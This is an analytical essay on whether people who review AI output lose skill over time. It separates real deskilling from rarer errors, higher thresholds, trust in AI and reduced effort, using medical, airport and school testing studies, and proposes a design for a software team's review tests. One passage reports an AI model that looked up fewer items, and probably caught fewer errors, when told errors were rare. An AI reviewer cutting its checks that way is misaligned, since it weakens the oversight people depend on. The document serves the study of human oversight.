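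Budzyń's team in Poland counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm, while Pedersen's team in Norway counted polyps that the endoscopist judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres across. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI helped endoscopists find more adenomas under 10 millimetres, including those of 5 millimetres or less. If AI mostly takes over the search for tiny growths, endoscopists may first lose practice at finding those. The Polish figures would include much of this loss, while the Norwegian figures would leave most of it out. The loss would also be less dangerous, since tiny polyps seldom become cancer.

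The experienced Norwegians may not have relied on the software much, so they would have had little reason to lose skill. Their rate didn't rise when they had it, and Pedersen's team suggests that some experienced doctors dislike such tools and don't use them effectively. The Norwegians had also agreed to take part in a study that counted the polyps they found, and people may try harder when they know someone is counting, whereas Budzyń's team used existing records.

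Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues that followed unaided colonoscopies for three years after AI came into use and found no fall in detection. Like the Polish study, it measured unaided work while AI was still in use, so its result counts against the idea that this timing alone is enough to cause a loss. However, the endoscopists may have gained enough experience over the three years to offset any loss of skill.

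Yuichi Mori, an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm that deskilling happens. A temporary drop in unaided performance remains a real possibility, but there is little evidence so far of a lasting one. Most of these studies followed people for weeks or months, however, and skills may take much longer to fade. Scientific American also describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

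### Unaided work and the catching of AI errors

All of these studies tested how well people work without AI. A reviewer instead has to decide what is wrong with the AI's output, and she may do that better or worse than the unaided task.

Rani's team removed the six news items that the chatbot misjudged, so by their own judgment participants had no chatbot mistakes to catch. AI wrote the fake items, but participants weren't checking the work of an assistant they relied on. Pedersen's team observed endoscopists using AI, which can overlook a polyp or mark healthy tissue. However, the team counted the polyps that endoscopists found, not the false marks they dismissed or the polyps they spotted after the software had missed them. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to testing whether people catch AI errors, but a programmer taking a quiz knows she is being tested, while an engineer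 reviewing routine changes at work may expect them to be fine.

Skill at reviewing AI output and skill at working unaided could change in opposite directions. An endoscopist who finds fewer polyps alone may still be good at dismissing the software's false marks, because she does it every day. An engineer who could find a bug in a quiz may approve the same bug at work because the tests passed. The two skills should be closest when nothing in the AI's output hints at the error. If the software doesn't mark a polyp, or a model leaves a necessary check out of its code, the reviewer has to notice the gap herself. Park's readers found omissions the hardest flaws to spot, so a loss of unaided skill might do the most damage where reviewers are already weakest.

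Researchers could test this directly with recordings of colonoscopies in which the software missed a polyp or marked healthy tissue. They would show the same recordings to endoscopists before and after a year of using the software, and to a comparison group that worked without it. None of these studies did so.

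## Experiments in which detection falls though skill and errors stay the same

Rarer errors, growing trust in the AI and less careful checking can each lower the detection rate while skill and error difficulty stay the same. Researchers have tested each change by introducing it deliberately and keeping everything else as constant as they could.

### Rare errors

Error prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that contain an error. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested how prevalence affects detection in a different task. They showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and in 20 of 500 in another session on a different day. After every answer,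 the drivers learned whether they were right.

| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Threshold | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The drivers missed more than twice as large a share of the hazards when hazards were rare. All 16 also raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell a hazard from ordinary traffic, did not fall, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard. The clips were probably no harder when hazards were rare, because the researchers drew the clips for both sessions at random from the same collection. The drivers also did not look for less time, since every clip was equally long.

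A higher threshold is often a sensible response to rarity. If only 4 percent of clips contain a hazard, an ambiguous clip is probably harmless. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set her threshold at

ln(share of correct outputs / share of wrong outputs) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For someone with the drivers' sensitivity, this gives 0 when half of the outputs are wrong and about 1.3 when 4 percent are. The drivers raised their threshold by 0.75, a little over half as much. If a missed error costs more than a false alarm, as it does on the road, the best threshold is lower, but it still rises by the same amount as errors become rarer.

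The software team's detection rate could therefore be falling because errors have become rarer. In the first year, 10 percent of its code changes contained an error. If the new model makes an error in only 4 percent of changes, and the engineers raise their threshold by the full amount the formula gives, their detection rate will fall from 70 to about 50 percent. If they adjust only as much as the drivers did, errors have to fall to about 2 percent of changes to produce the same drop. In the first case, the team is also better off, because it misses about 20 errors in every 1,000 changes instead of 30.

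Whether engineers would adjust like this depends on whether they know how rare errors are. When Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated the experiment with new drivers and no feedback after each answer, the effect almost vanished. Drivers missed 26.6 percent of rare hazards and 23.6 percent of common ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When drivers heard only about the hazards they had missed, they missed 25.6 percent of rare hazards and 16.1 percent of common ones, a smaller gap than with full feedback.

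Code reviewers tend to learn about their false alarms sooner than about the bugs they missed. An engineer who sends back a good change may hear within the hour that nothing was wrong with it, while a missed bug may take months to surface, if it ever does. Kosovicheva's team suggests that drivers get similar feedback, because most of their everyday mistakes are needless braking, and that noticing these mistakes may make them slower to react to real hazards.

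Warning people doesn't seem to help much. In another experiment, drivers missed 36.6 percent of hazards in a session where 10 percent of clips contained one, and 56.9 percent in a session where 1 percent did. Half of the 32 drivers had read a warning that people often miss things that rarely appear. The researchers detected no benefit from the warning, but each driver saw only five hazards in the 1 percent session, so they could have missed a modest one.

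The drivers saw only glimpses of a road, while an engineer might spend an hour on a code change. However, Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite research that found the same effect among expert readers of mammograms in a clinic. They also note that people looking for rare targets often stop before they have searched the whole image. Reviewers who set their own pace may therefore respond to rarity both by demanding more evidence and by searching less. The drivers could only do the former, so their steady sensitivity may not carry over to engineers.

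### Changing only the feedback

A field experiment shows that an organisation can easily shift its reviewers' threshold without meaning to. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run with DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which the researchers describe as cancerous cells.

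The app did not give participants the correct answer for two thirds of the images. In every group, 20 percent of these images showed blasts. For the remaining third, the app gave the correct answer after each judgment and used the results to rank participants for prizes. Epping's team varied only the share of blasts among these feedback images, which was 20 percent for some participants and 50 percent for others.

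When 20 percent of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the blasts among the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the healthy cells. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so their mistakes were much more evenly balanced. The app assigned users to groups at random, and the images without feedback were the same for everyone. But when the feedback images are included, blasts made up about 30 percent of all the images the second group saw, compared with 20 percent for the first.

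Misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions, as they would if the threshold had shifted. Better evidence that participants could still recognise the cells comes from a part of the experiment in which they gave the probability that a cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. Epping's team adjusted each person's probabilities for that person's bias and averaged nine of them for each image. In the group with few blasts among the feedback images, these averages missed about 55 percent of blasts. The team then applied the same formula to every average, which raised those that were too low, and the miss rate fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms at only about 3 percent. The formula used no other information about the cells, so the averages must already have separated blasts from healthy cells quite well, even though many blasts fell below the cutoff.

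Having several people review each output doesn't solve the problem, because they all miss more errors when errors are rare. If three reviewers each catch 40 percent of errors independently, a majority vote catches only 35 percent. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in data from an earlier experiment with students. When 10 percent of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. The students got no feedback during the main part of the experiment, but the researchers had told them what share of the cells were blasts. So people can react to rarity without constant feedback, and an engineer might do so simply because she has heard that the new model rarely makes mistakes.

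Models trained on biased labels can also become biased. Epping's team trained image classifiers on the yes-or-no labels from the group that saw few blasts in its feedback images. The pooled labels missed 28 percent of blasts, and the classifiers missed 24 percent. A developer who trains a model on raters' verdicts could pass on the raters' reluctance to flag errors.

### How rarity can point to the wrong explanation

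Suppose a new model errs less often, and a software team's engineers raise their threshold for flagging an error as a result. Their skill hasn't changed and the errors are no harder to spot, but either could appear to have changed, depending on how the team tests its engineers.

The team might test its engineers in a separate session on a frozen set of changes, half of them wrong. The engineers know that errors are common in the test, so they lower their threshold for flagging a change and catch, say, 80 percent of the errors in both years. In live work, their detection rate has fallen from 70 to 50 percent. The team concludes that skill has held up and the new errors must be harder to spot, but it is wrong about the errors.

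Alternatively, the team might slip a few of the old errors into the normal stream of work. The engineers apply their new, higher threshold there and catch 50 percent of the old errors, down from 70 percent. The team then concludes, again wrongly, that the engineers have lost skill. If the team slips in many old errors, it makes errors more common, as the extra blasts did on DiagnosUs, and so changes the threshold it is trying to measure.

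To catch this mistake, the team needs the false alarm rate and the error prevalence for every period, in both tests and live work. The false alarm rate would show the shift in threshold, and the prevalence would suggest a reason for it. The prevalence would not prove that rarer errors caused the shift, because growing trust in the model can also lead engineers to approve its work more readily.

### Trust in the source

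Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the effect of trust by changing only who was said to have graded the work. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. The score was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair score before giving their own.

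The researchers measured how far each teacher's final score was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.39 points when the unfairly low score was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's, a raw difference of 14 percent. After the researchers adjusted for teachers' subject, county and background, the difference was about 0.3 points, or 22 percent of the gap under the human label. So teachers corrected an unfairly low score less when they thought an AI had given it.

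In the lenient version, the gap was 1.93 points for a colleague's score and 1.81 for an AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. That isn't strong evidence that the label made no difference, because the uncertainty was large enough to include an effect as big as the one in the harsh version. The researchers also tested the two versions against each other directly and found that the label mattered more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

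Neither lost skill nor harder errors can explain the harsh result, because each teacher saw a randomly assigned label on the same exercise. It is less clear what did change. The most natural reading is that teachers set a higher threshold for overruling an AI than for overruling a colleague. But some may have trusted the AI's score enough to skim the list of answers, which would be a loss of effort. The experiment also included no correct scores, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

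Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of the grader, and attribute most of the harsh result to the AI's higher perceived ability. But teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also answered these questions after giving their score, so they may have been justifying it. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between some of these groups and the rest are uncertain. If the differences are real, the people most likely to volunteer to review AI output may also be the most likely to defer to it.

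Messages from an AI tool can have a similar effect even if nobody's view of the tool has changed. Patterson and Kunar asked students to look for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. Software displayed text messages about whether an image contained a cancer, and these were right for two thirds of the images. The students relied on the messages too much and so made more mistakes on the images where the messages were wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on suspicious images. If the software team introduces an AI tool that marks changes as free of problems, the engineers may start to miss more of the errors that the tool misses, even though their skill hasn't declined.

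In a long-running study, growing trust in the model is easy to confuse with declining reviewer skill or harder-to-spot errors, because trust tends to grow along with the model's reputation. The best check is to show reviewers the same outputs under different, randomly assigned labels and repeat this every year. If the gap between the labels widens, trust has changed. The outputs should include correct ones, so that researchers can count false alarms, and errors in both directions, since a study with only overly lenient scores might have found no effect. If a frozen set of outputs carried the old model's name in the first year, it should carry the same name later, or no name in either year.

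### Less effort

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied how people's effort changes when they know their AI is good. In his field experiment, described in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Each recruiter had an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, a nearly perfect one, or none. The recruiters knew how good their AI was.

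Recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate did better than those whose AI was 85 percent accurate. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply choose the candidate it recommended. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

The recruiters' overall performance isn't the same as their detection rate. The better AI made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may have been harder to notice, so this experiment holds errors fixed less strictly than the teacher experiment did. But harder errors alone would not explain why recruiters with the better AI did worse overall, since they also had fewer errors to catch. The difference in time spent suggests that they did worse because they put in less effort.

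In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 people online to judge whether statements from a database built on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50 percent.

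Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with effort, because the researchers found signs that the statements the AI rated with high confidence were also easier for people. A second stage of the experiment gives a cleaner estimate by comparing judgments made with and without the AI's probability. Seeing the probability shortened the average time from about 48 seconds to about 45. The reduction was 7 seconds for statements the AI rated more than 75 percent likely to be true, but about 1 second for those with uncertain ratings.

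Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much worse people's own information became as a result. For statements that the AI rated as probably false, the chance that a person's own research pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points, while for all other statements it hardly changed. People can therefore spend noticeably less time without becoming much worse at the task, perhaps because the extra seconds added little information.

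Even so, changes in effort could make detection fall as models improve. In a 2026 revision, the researchers compared the AI from the experiment, GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model that could search the web. GPT-4o gave 45.5 percent of statements between a 33 and 69 percent chance of being true, while the newer model did so for only 13.9 percent. If people react to a confident AI as they did in the experiment, they will spend less time on the average statement with the newer model, even though the people themselves have not changed. The researchers also predict that people who see the newer model's probabilities would be right 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.4 percent for the model alone.

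People sometimes give an AI too little credit. Participants in this experiment would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident, and the researchers blame participants' overconfidence in their own research more than distrust of the AI. In earlier work, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. If such reviewers came to trust the AI more, their overall accuracy could rise while they caught fewer of its errors.

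Reduced effort is harder to distinguish from lost skill than a shift in threshold is. An engineer who reads only half of a change has less evidence to go on, so her sensitivity falls, just as it would if she had forgotten how to spot the error. The false alarm rate won't show which of the two happened. Records of how long she spent, which files she opened and whether she ran the code would help. The fact-checking experiment kept similar records of time and clicks on a search link. But less time doesn't always mean less care, since participants in the first stage of that experiment got faster with practice without losing accuracy.

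The team could settle the matter by giving its engineers old errors under two randomly assigned conditions. In one, they would review as they normally do. In the other, they would have a minimum reading time and get a bonus for every error caught. If the bonus and extra time bring the detection rate back to its first-year level, the engineers still have the skill and had stopped using it. The team would need first-year results under both conditions, though, because people generally catch more errors when someone pays them to look.

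## Long-running programmes that test people on known items

If the software team tests its engineers on old errors every year, it has to keep the test from changing, which can happen even when the questions stay the same. Schools, airports and breast screening clinics have dealt with this problem for decades.

### A fall in reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests large samples of American schoolchildren to compare what they know with what children of the same age knew in earlier years. In 1986, reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply from their 1984 level that the people running the programme did not believe them. They also doubted the results because scores for 13-year-olds and scores in other subjects looked normal, and publishers of other reading tests had seen no similar drop (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*).

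NAEP's staff first looked for a mistake. They even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the children. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes to the test might have caused the fall, but they couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had. The software team is in the same position with its two detection rates.

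*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes a separate panel that the US Education Department appointed. The panel found that NAEP held the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked more background questions. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. Stricter graduation rules may have led weaker students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who stayed. One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

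NAEP collected new data in 1988 to get further, giving the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. Statisticians call this a bridge. If the samples are alike, any difference between the two versions' scores must come from the versions. The 1984 version's scores also show how much students changed between 1984 and 1988, because the test was the same both times.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The steep fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. That implies that changes to the test caused most of it, although *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement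 Trends* (Zwick, 1992) says only that the changed order and context of the questions were part of the cause. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and admitted that they did not fully understand the results.

The Rasch model doesn't account for the setting in which people answer a question. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that a question's position, the questions around it and the time allowed always affect results, sometimes enough to hide a small change over time. The same could happen with the software team's frozen errors. If the team moves to a new code review tool between the two years, engineers might catch fewer of the old errors only because the tool shows less of the surrounding code. To check, the team could run its own bridge study, showing the old errors in the old tool to a random half of its engineers and in the new tool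 to the rest.

### Questions that age

After the anomaly, NAEP kept its main test, which can change with the curriculum, separate from a long-term trend test that uses the same booklets and procedures each time. Even an unchanged question can become easier for reasons other than skill. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes Zwick's example of a question about acid rain that NAEP used in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. It became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had become better at science. Similarly, an old bug could become easier to spot after a similar one caused a famous outage, even if engineers' general skill hadn't changed.

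Questions can also go out of date. The 1970 mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that NAEP's governing board left science out of the 2004 trend test because its content was seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements. NAEP also changed its procedures that year, but this time it ran the old and new versions side by side, giving the old one to about 14,000 students in each subject. The two sets of results differed by only a few points.

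NAEP tests different children each time, so few of them could have seen a question before. The software team lacks this advantage and is more like airports, because it would be showing the same errors to the same engineers.

### Images of weapons in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, but almost none of the bags contain one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. These weapons are planted errors, which are placed in the normal stream of work to see whether the reviewer catches them. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 comment by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on radar operators and factory inspectors.

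Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a system that typically adds images of weapons to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the software tells her immediately whether it had inserted one. If it had, it records a hit, and she checks the bag again without the image. If it hadn't, staff search the bag. If she lets an inserted weapon through, the software records a miss. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level must have more training. The inserted images also let screeners see weapons more often, which should make them less likely to miss one.

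Buser's team analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million inserted images. The average hit rate was below 90 percent for the first two and a half years and about 90 percent or more after that. Screeners' scores also became more alike, and as most of them neared the maximum, the images became less useful for telling good screeners from weaker ones.

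The team measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for rough comparisons, took about 93 images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. For decisions that affect a person's job, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in the last period would have taken 728 images, and no screener saw that many.

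These numbers would be a problem for the software team. If its engineers differed as much as the screeners did at first, and it planted an error in 3 percent of code changes, an engineer would have to review about 3,100 changes to see 93 planted errors. That would take more than a year at ten changes a day. The team could pool its engineers' results to track the group, but it would learn little about any one engineer.

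### Better screeners or familiar images

The rising hit rate, like the software team's falling one, has more than one possible explanation. Screeners may have improved through experience, training or better hiring, or they may have grown used to the images. Buser's team says it can't separate these explanations with its data.

The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images, and replaced at least 10 percent of the images every year. A screener saw about 345 inserted images every six months, or about 2,800 in four years. She therefore saw each image roughly once, so memorising individual images probably explains little of the rise. But each weapon appeared in four images, taken from different angles. If the two libraries held different weapons, a typical screener saw each weapon about four times, always in a different bag. Screeners may have learned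 to recognise some of the weapons this way.

A screener may also learn what inserted images look like in general. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of these images and judged that 34 percent had visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above a laptop. Replacing the images doesn't solve this, because a screener who has learned to notice floating objects can notice them in new images too. Still, the researchers argue that the system serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic.

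A planted software bug could stand out in a similar way. If the team inserts an old model's error into a newer model's code, the two may differ in style, such as in how they name things. An engineer might send the change back because that part looks odd, without understanding the bug.

Airports can check results on inserted images against covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Buser's team compared the two using about 1,200 covert tests. Screeners caught 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. Screeners whose hit rate on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a smuggled item. For an average screener, that would raise the chance of catching it from 79 to about 85 percent. Hit rates on inserted images therefore give some indication of how good a screener is,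 but they overstate how many real weapons she would find.

The covert tests might also have shown why the hit rate rose. If screeners had really improved, they should have caught more of the smuggled items too, since those didn't come from the library. But Buser's team didn't report covert results by year, and the statistical model that links them to the inserted images leaves out the date. With about 300 covert tests a year, a comparison of two years could have detected a change of about 7 percentage points or more, but probably not a smaller one.

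The records also cannot show whether screeners had simply started flagging more bags. The software logged only total counts of rejected bags with no inserted weapon, and many of those did break the rules, for example by containing too much liquid, so the researchers had no false alarm rate. Some systems for checked luggage avoid this problem by showing complete pre-recorded bags, some with a weapon and some without. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and remove unrealistic ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends a large library that represents the weapons screeners need to find, and notes that a weapon's angle and the clutter in the bag change how hard the weapon is to see.

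Results from inserted images are more reliable over short periods, because screeners have no time to learn the library. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study that used them to track screeners during a shift and found that performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The software team could similarly plant errors to see whether engineers catch fewer of them late in the day.

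### Mammograms with known outcomes

Everyone who reads mammograms for the UK's breast screening programme must take part in PERFORMS, which has tested readers for more than 30 years. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*, describe its sets of 60 cases, released twice a year, which mix difficult cancers with normal and benign mammograms. Biopsies confirmed every cancer, and a normal case is included only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal. Readers mark the cases online, see the right answers at the end and later learn how they compare with readers across the country.

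Everyone reads the same cases, so readers' scores are easier to compare than their results in the clinic. Finding out how many cancers a reader had missed in the clinic would also take years, because some show up only at a later screening.

PERFORMS scores weakly predict clinical results. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and in the clinic was 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the differences between readers. The scheme flagged 56 of them for scoring far below their peers on at least one test. In the clinic, these readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. Smaller studies of test sets in breast screening have found correlations ranging from none to more than 0.5.

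The low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the test is poor, because the clinical record is itself noisy. A reader who met the study's minimum of 4,500 women over three years would have found about 35 cancers. Chance alone would typically shift that number by about 6, or 17 percent, and the actual spread between readers was about 20 percent, so even a perfect test could not have matched the record closely. The software team would have the same problem if it checked its frozen test against the bugs that each engineer missed in live work.

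Readers may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. About a third of the cases in a PERFORMS set are cancers, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in the clinic, and no patient suffers if the reader gets one wrong. The English readers recalled for further checks 37 percent of the women in the test and about 5 percent of women in the clinic. Most of that gap is due to the higher share of cancers in the test, but a lower threshold for recall could add to it.

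*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compares the clinical detection rates of 41 readers before and after they first took a test. Readers who caught more cancers in the test improved more (a correlation of 0.69), but so did those who wrongly flagged more healthy women. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from readers who were simply more willing to recall patients.

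### Why PERFORMS can't show a shared decline

A reader's PERFORMS result depends on how she compares with other readers, and the cases change from round to round. The scheme is good at finding a reader who has fallen behind the others. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) found in *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* that 2.7 percent of readers in an international screening trial that used the test had extremely low cancer detection. But the scheme can't detect a loss of skill that all readers share, as with the comparison of Ana and Ben, because lower scores might mean that the new cases were harder.

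An optional set of cases that PERFORMS offered in October 2021 shows the difficulty. UK readers had been recalling more and more healthy women, and the set was designed to help them recognise features that don't need further checks. Chen's team compared 317 readers' results in the rounds before and after it and found that they recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. The extra set may have worked as intended, but the two rounds used different cases, and the later ones might have looked less suspicious. Comparing these readers with a group who had skipped the extra set would have helped to separate the two explanations.

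Taking a test can therefore change the people who take it, and so can remembering it. One Australian study, *Radiologist Self-training*, counted only each radiologist's first reading of each set of mammograms. The software team can't do this if it wants to show the same errors to the same engineers every year. It could split its old errors into several sets of similar difficulty and show each engineer a set that she hasn't seen.

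Fixed cases can test both software and people. Radiology Business describes a study that compared an AI system with 552 human readers on 120 PERFORMS examinations. The AI caught 91 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 77 percent of the other cases, while the readers averaged 90 and 76 percent. A clinic could give the same examinations to each new version of the software to see whether it had improved.

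### Weapons and tumours don't change with each release

The airport and the breast clinics have a much easier job than the software team because the things they look for stay nearly the same. A knife looks the same on an X-ray in 2019 as in 2015 if the machine is the same, and Buser's team left out data from new scanners that the airport was trying. Tumours don't become subtler when a company releases a new product, so a reader who still finds the cancers in ten-year-old mammograms is very likely to be good at finding cancers today.

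An engineer who still catches a 2024 model's bugs may not be good at catching a 2026 model's, as the earlier example of timing bugs showed. Airports can replace a tenth of their images each year with other images of guns and bombs, and the library will still represent the same threat. But when the software team replaces old errors with ones from a new model, it changes the test it is trying to keep constant.

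NAEP comes closest to the team's situation, since what schools teach does change. Its trend test avoids changing content by measuring what teachers and reading experts cared about around 1980, and its results don't always agree with the main test's. In Kolen's example of high school writing, the main test showed larger relative gains than the trend test. Both results could be right, because the two tests measure different things.

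The 1990 report recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive tests. With yearly tests, the software team would have to wait at least a year before using a new model's errors to measure trends, and by then its engineers might well be reviewing code from another model.

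## How to hold error difficulty fixed across model generations

Methods from schools, airports and clinics each solve part of the software team's problem. To solve the rest, the team has to store errors from every model release, show old and new errors together to the same engineers, and compare engineers who use AI with those who don't.

Three papers propose parts of such a study. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how an organisation could measure its reviewers' ability to detect errors without AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, designs a test of how well people judge new claims after using an AI fact-checker. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, work out how to assign AI help at random when its effects build up over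 time. None of the papers reports a full run of its design. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the AI tool never changes during the study, whereas the software team's tool changes with every release.

### Storing each release's errors

When the team adopts a new model, it draws a random sample of the model's code changes and finds out which are wrong. It saves each change with the surrounding code, the tests and the request that produced it, so an engineer can later review it under the same conditions. Trattner advises researchers to archive model versions, prompts and outputs where they can. The team may be unable to collect the sample later, because the company that runs the model may withdraw it.

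The sample needs correct changes as well as wrong ones, because the team has to count false alarms. The people who label the changes should have as much time as they need, and the team shouldn't test them on those changes later. Some bugs appear only in live use, so the team should let a change run for a while before counting it as correct.

Planting errors would be quicker, but how hard they are to spot depends on who plants them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test for AI reviewers made by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the test was useless, and making subtler ones meant deleting text as well as adding mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29 percent of the planted errors that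 were 2 points off and 55 percent of those 4 points off. Planted errors can show whether engineers' skill has changed, because the errors stay the same, but the team needs errors that the models made themselves to show whether a new model's errors are harder to spot.

The team should also give each new model the same batch of old tasks. People tend to give better models harder work, and errors in harder work may be harder to spot whichever model makes them. If the new model's errors are harder to spot than the old model's in daily work but not on the old tasks, the change in the work is the likelier cause.

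### Showing old and new errors together

Suppose the team has stored 112 wrong changes and 112 correct ones from the first release, and has 32 engineers. It divides the changes into four sets, each with 28 wrong and 28 correct, and matches the sets by kind of bug, size of change and part of the product. It also divides the engineers into four groups. Each group starts with a different set and moves to the next one each round, so no engineer sees the same change twice in four rounds of testing.

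The team uses every set at every date, so an easy set raises the results equally each time. Without this rotation, the team could mistake a harder set for a loss of skill. Trattner warns that a difference between scores on two sets of unknown difficulty doesn't measure skill loss.

At the second date, each engineer reviews 28 wrong changes from the old model, 28 from the new one and 56 correct changes, half from each model. The changes come in random order without the model's name. Half are wrong, as at the first date. That share is far higher than in live work, so engineers will probably flag changes more readily than usual, and the test can't measure how many errors they catch on an ordinary day. But if only one change in ten were wrong, each engineer would have to review 560 changes instead of 112 to see the same number of errors.

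The share of errors has to stay constant because it affects how people treat an AI's work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people used an AI tool for making diagrams that erred 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less.

The team should also tell engineers the same thing about the errors in each model generation. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts, 30 percent of which contained an error. When the researchers told it that only 3 percent did, it looked up about seven fewer items per draft. It may have missed more errors as a result, since in another part of the experiment it caught none of the errors with no lookups, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The experiment tested a single AI model, so it isn't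 direct evidence about people, but engineers who hear that the new model is nearly perfect might also check less.

Engineers shouldn't learn the right answers until the study ends, because feedback would teach them and could move their threshold. Trattner points out that even a first test without feedback gives people some practice at checking.

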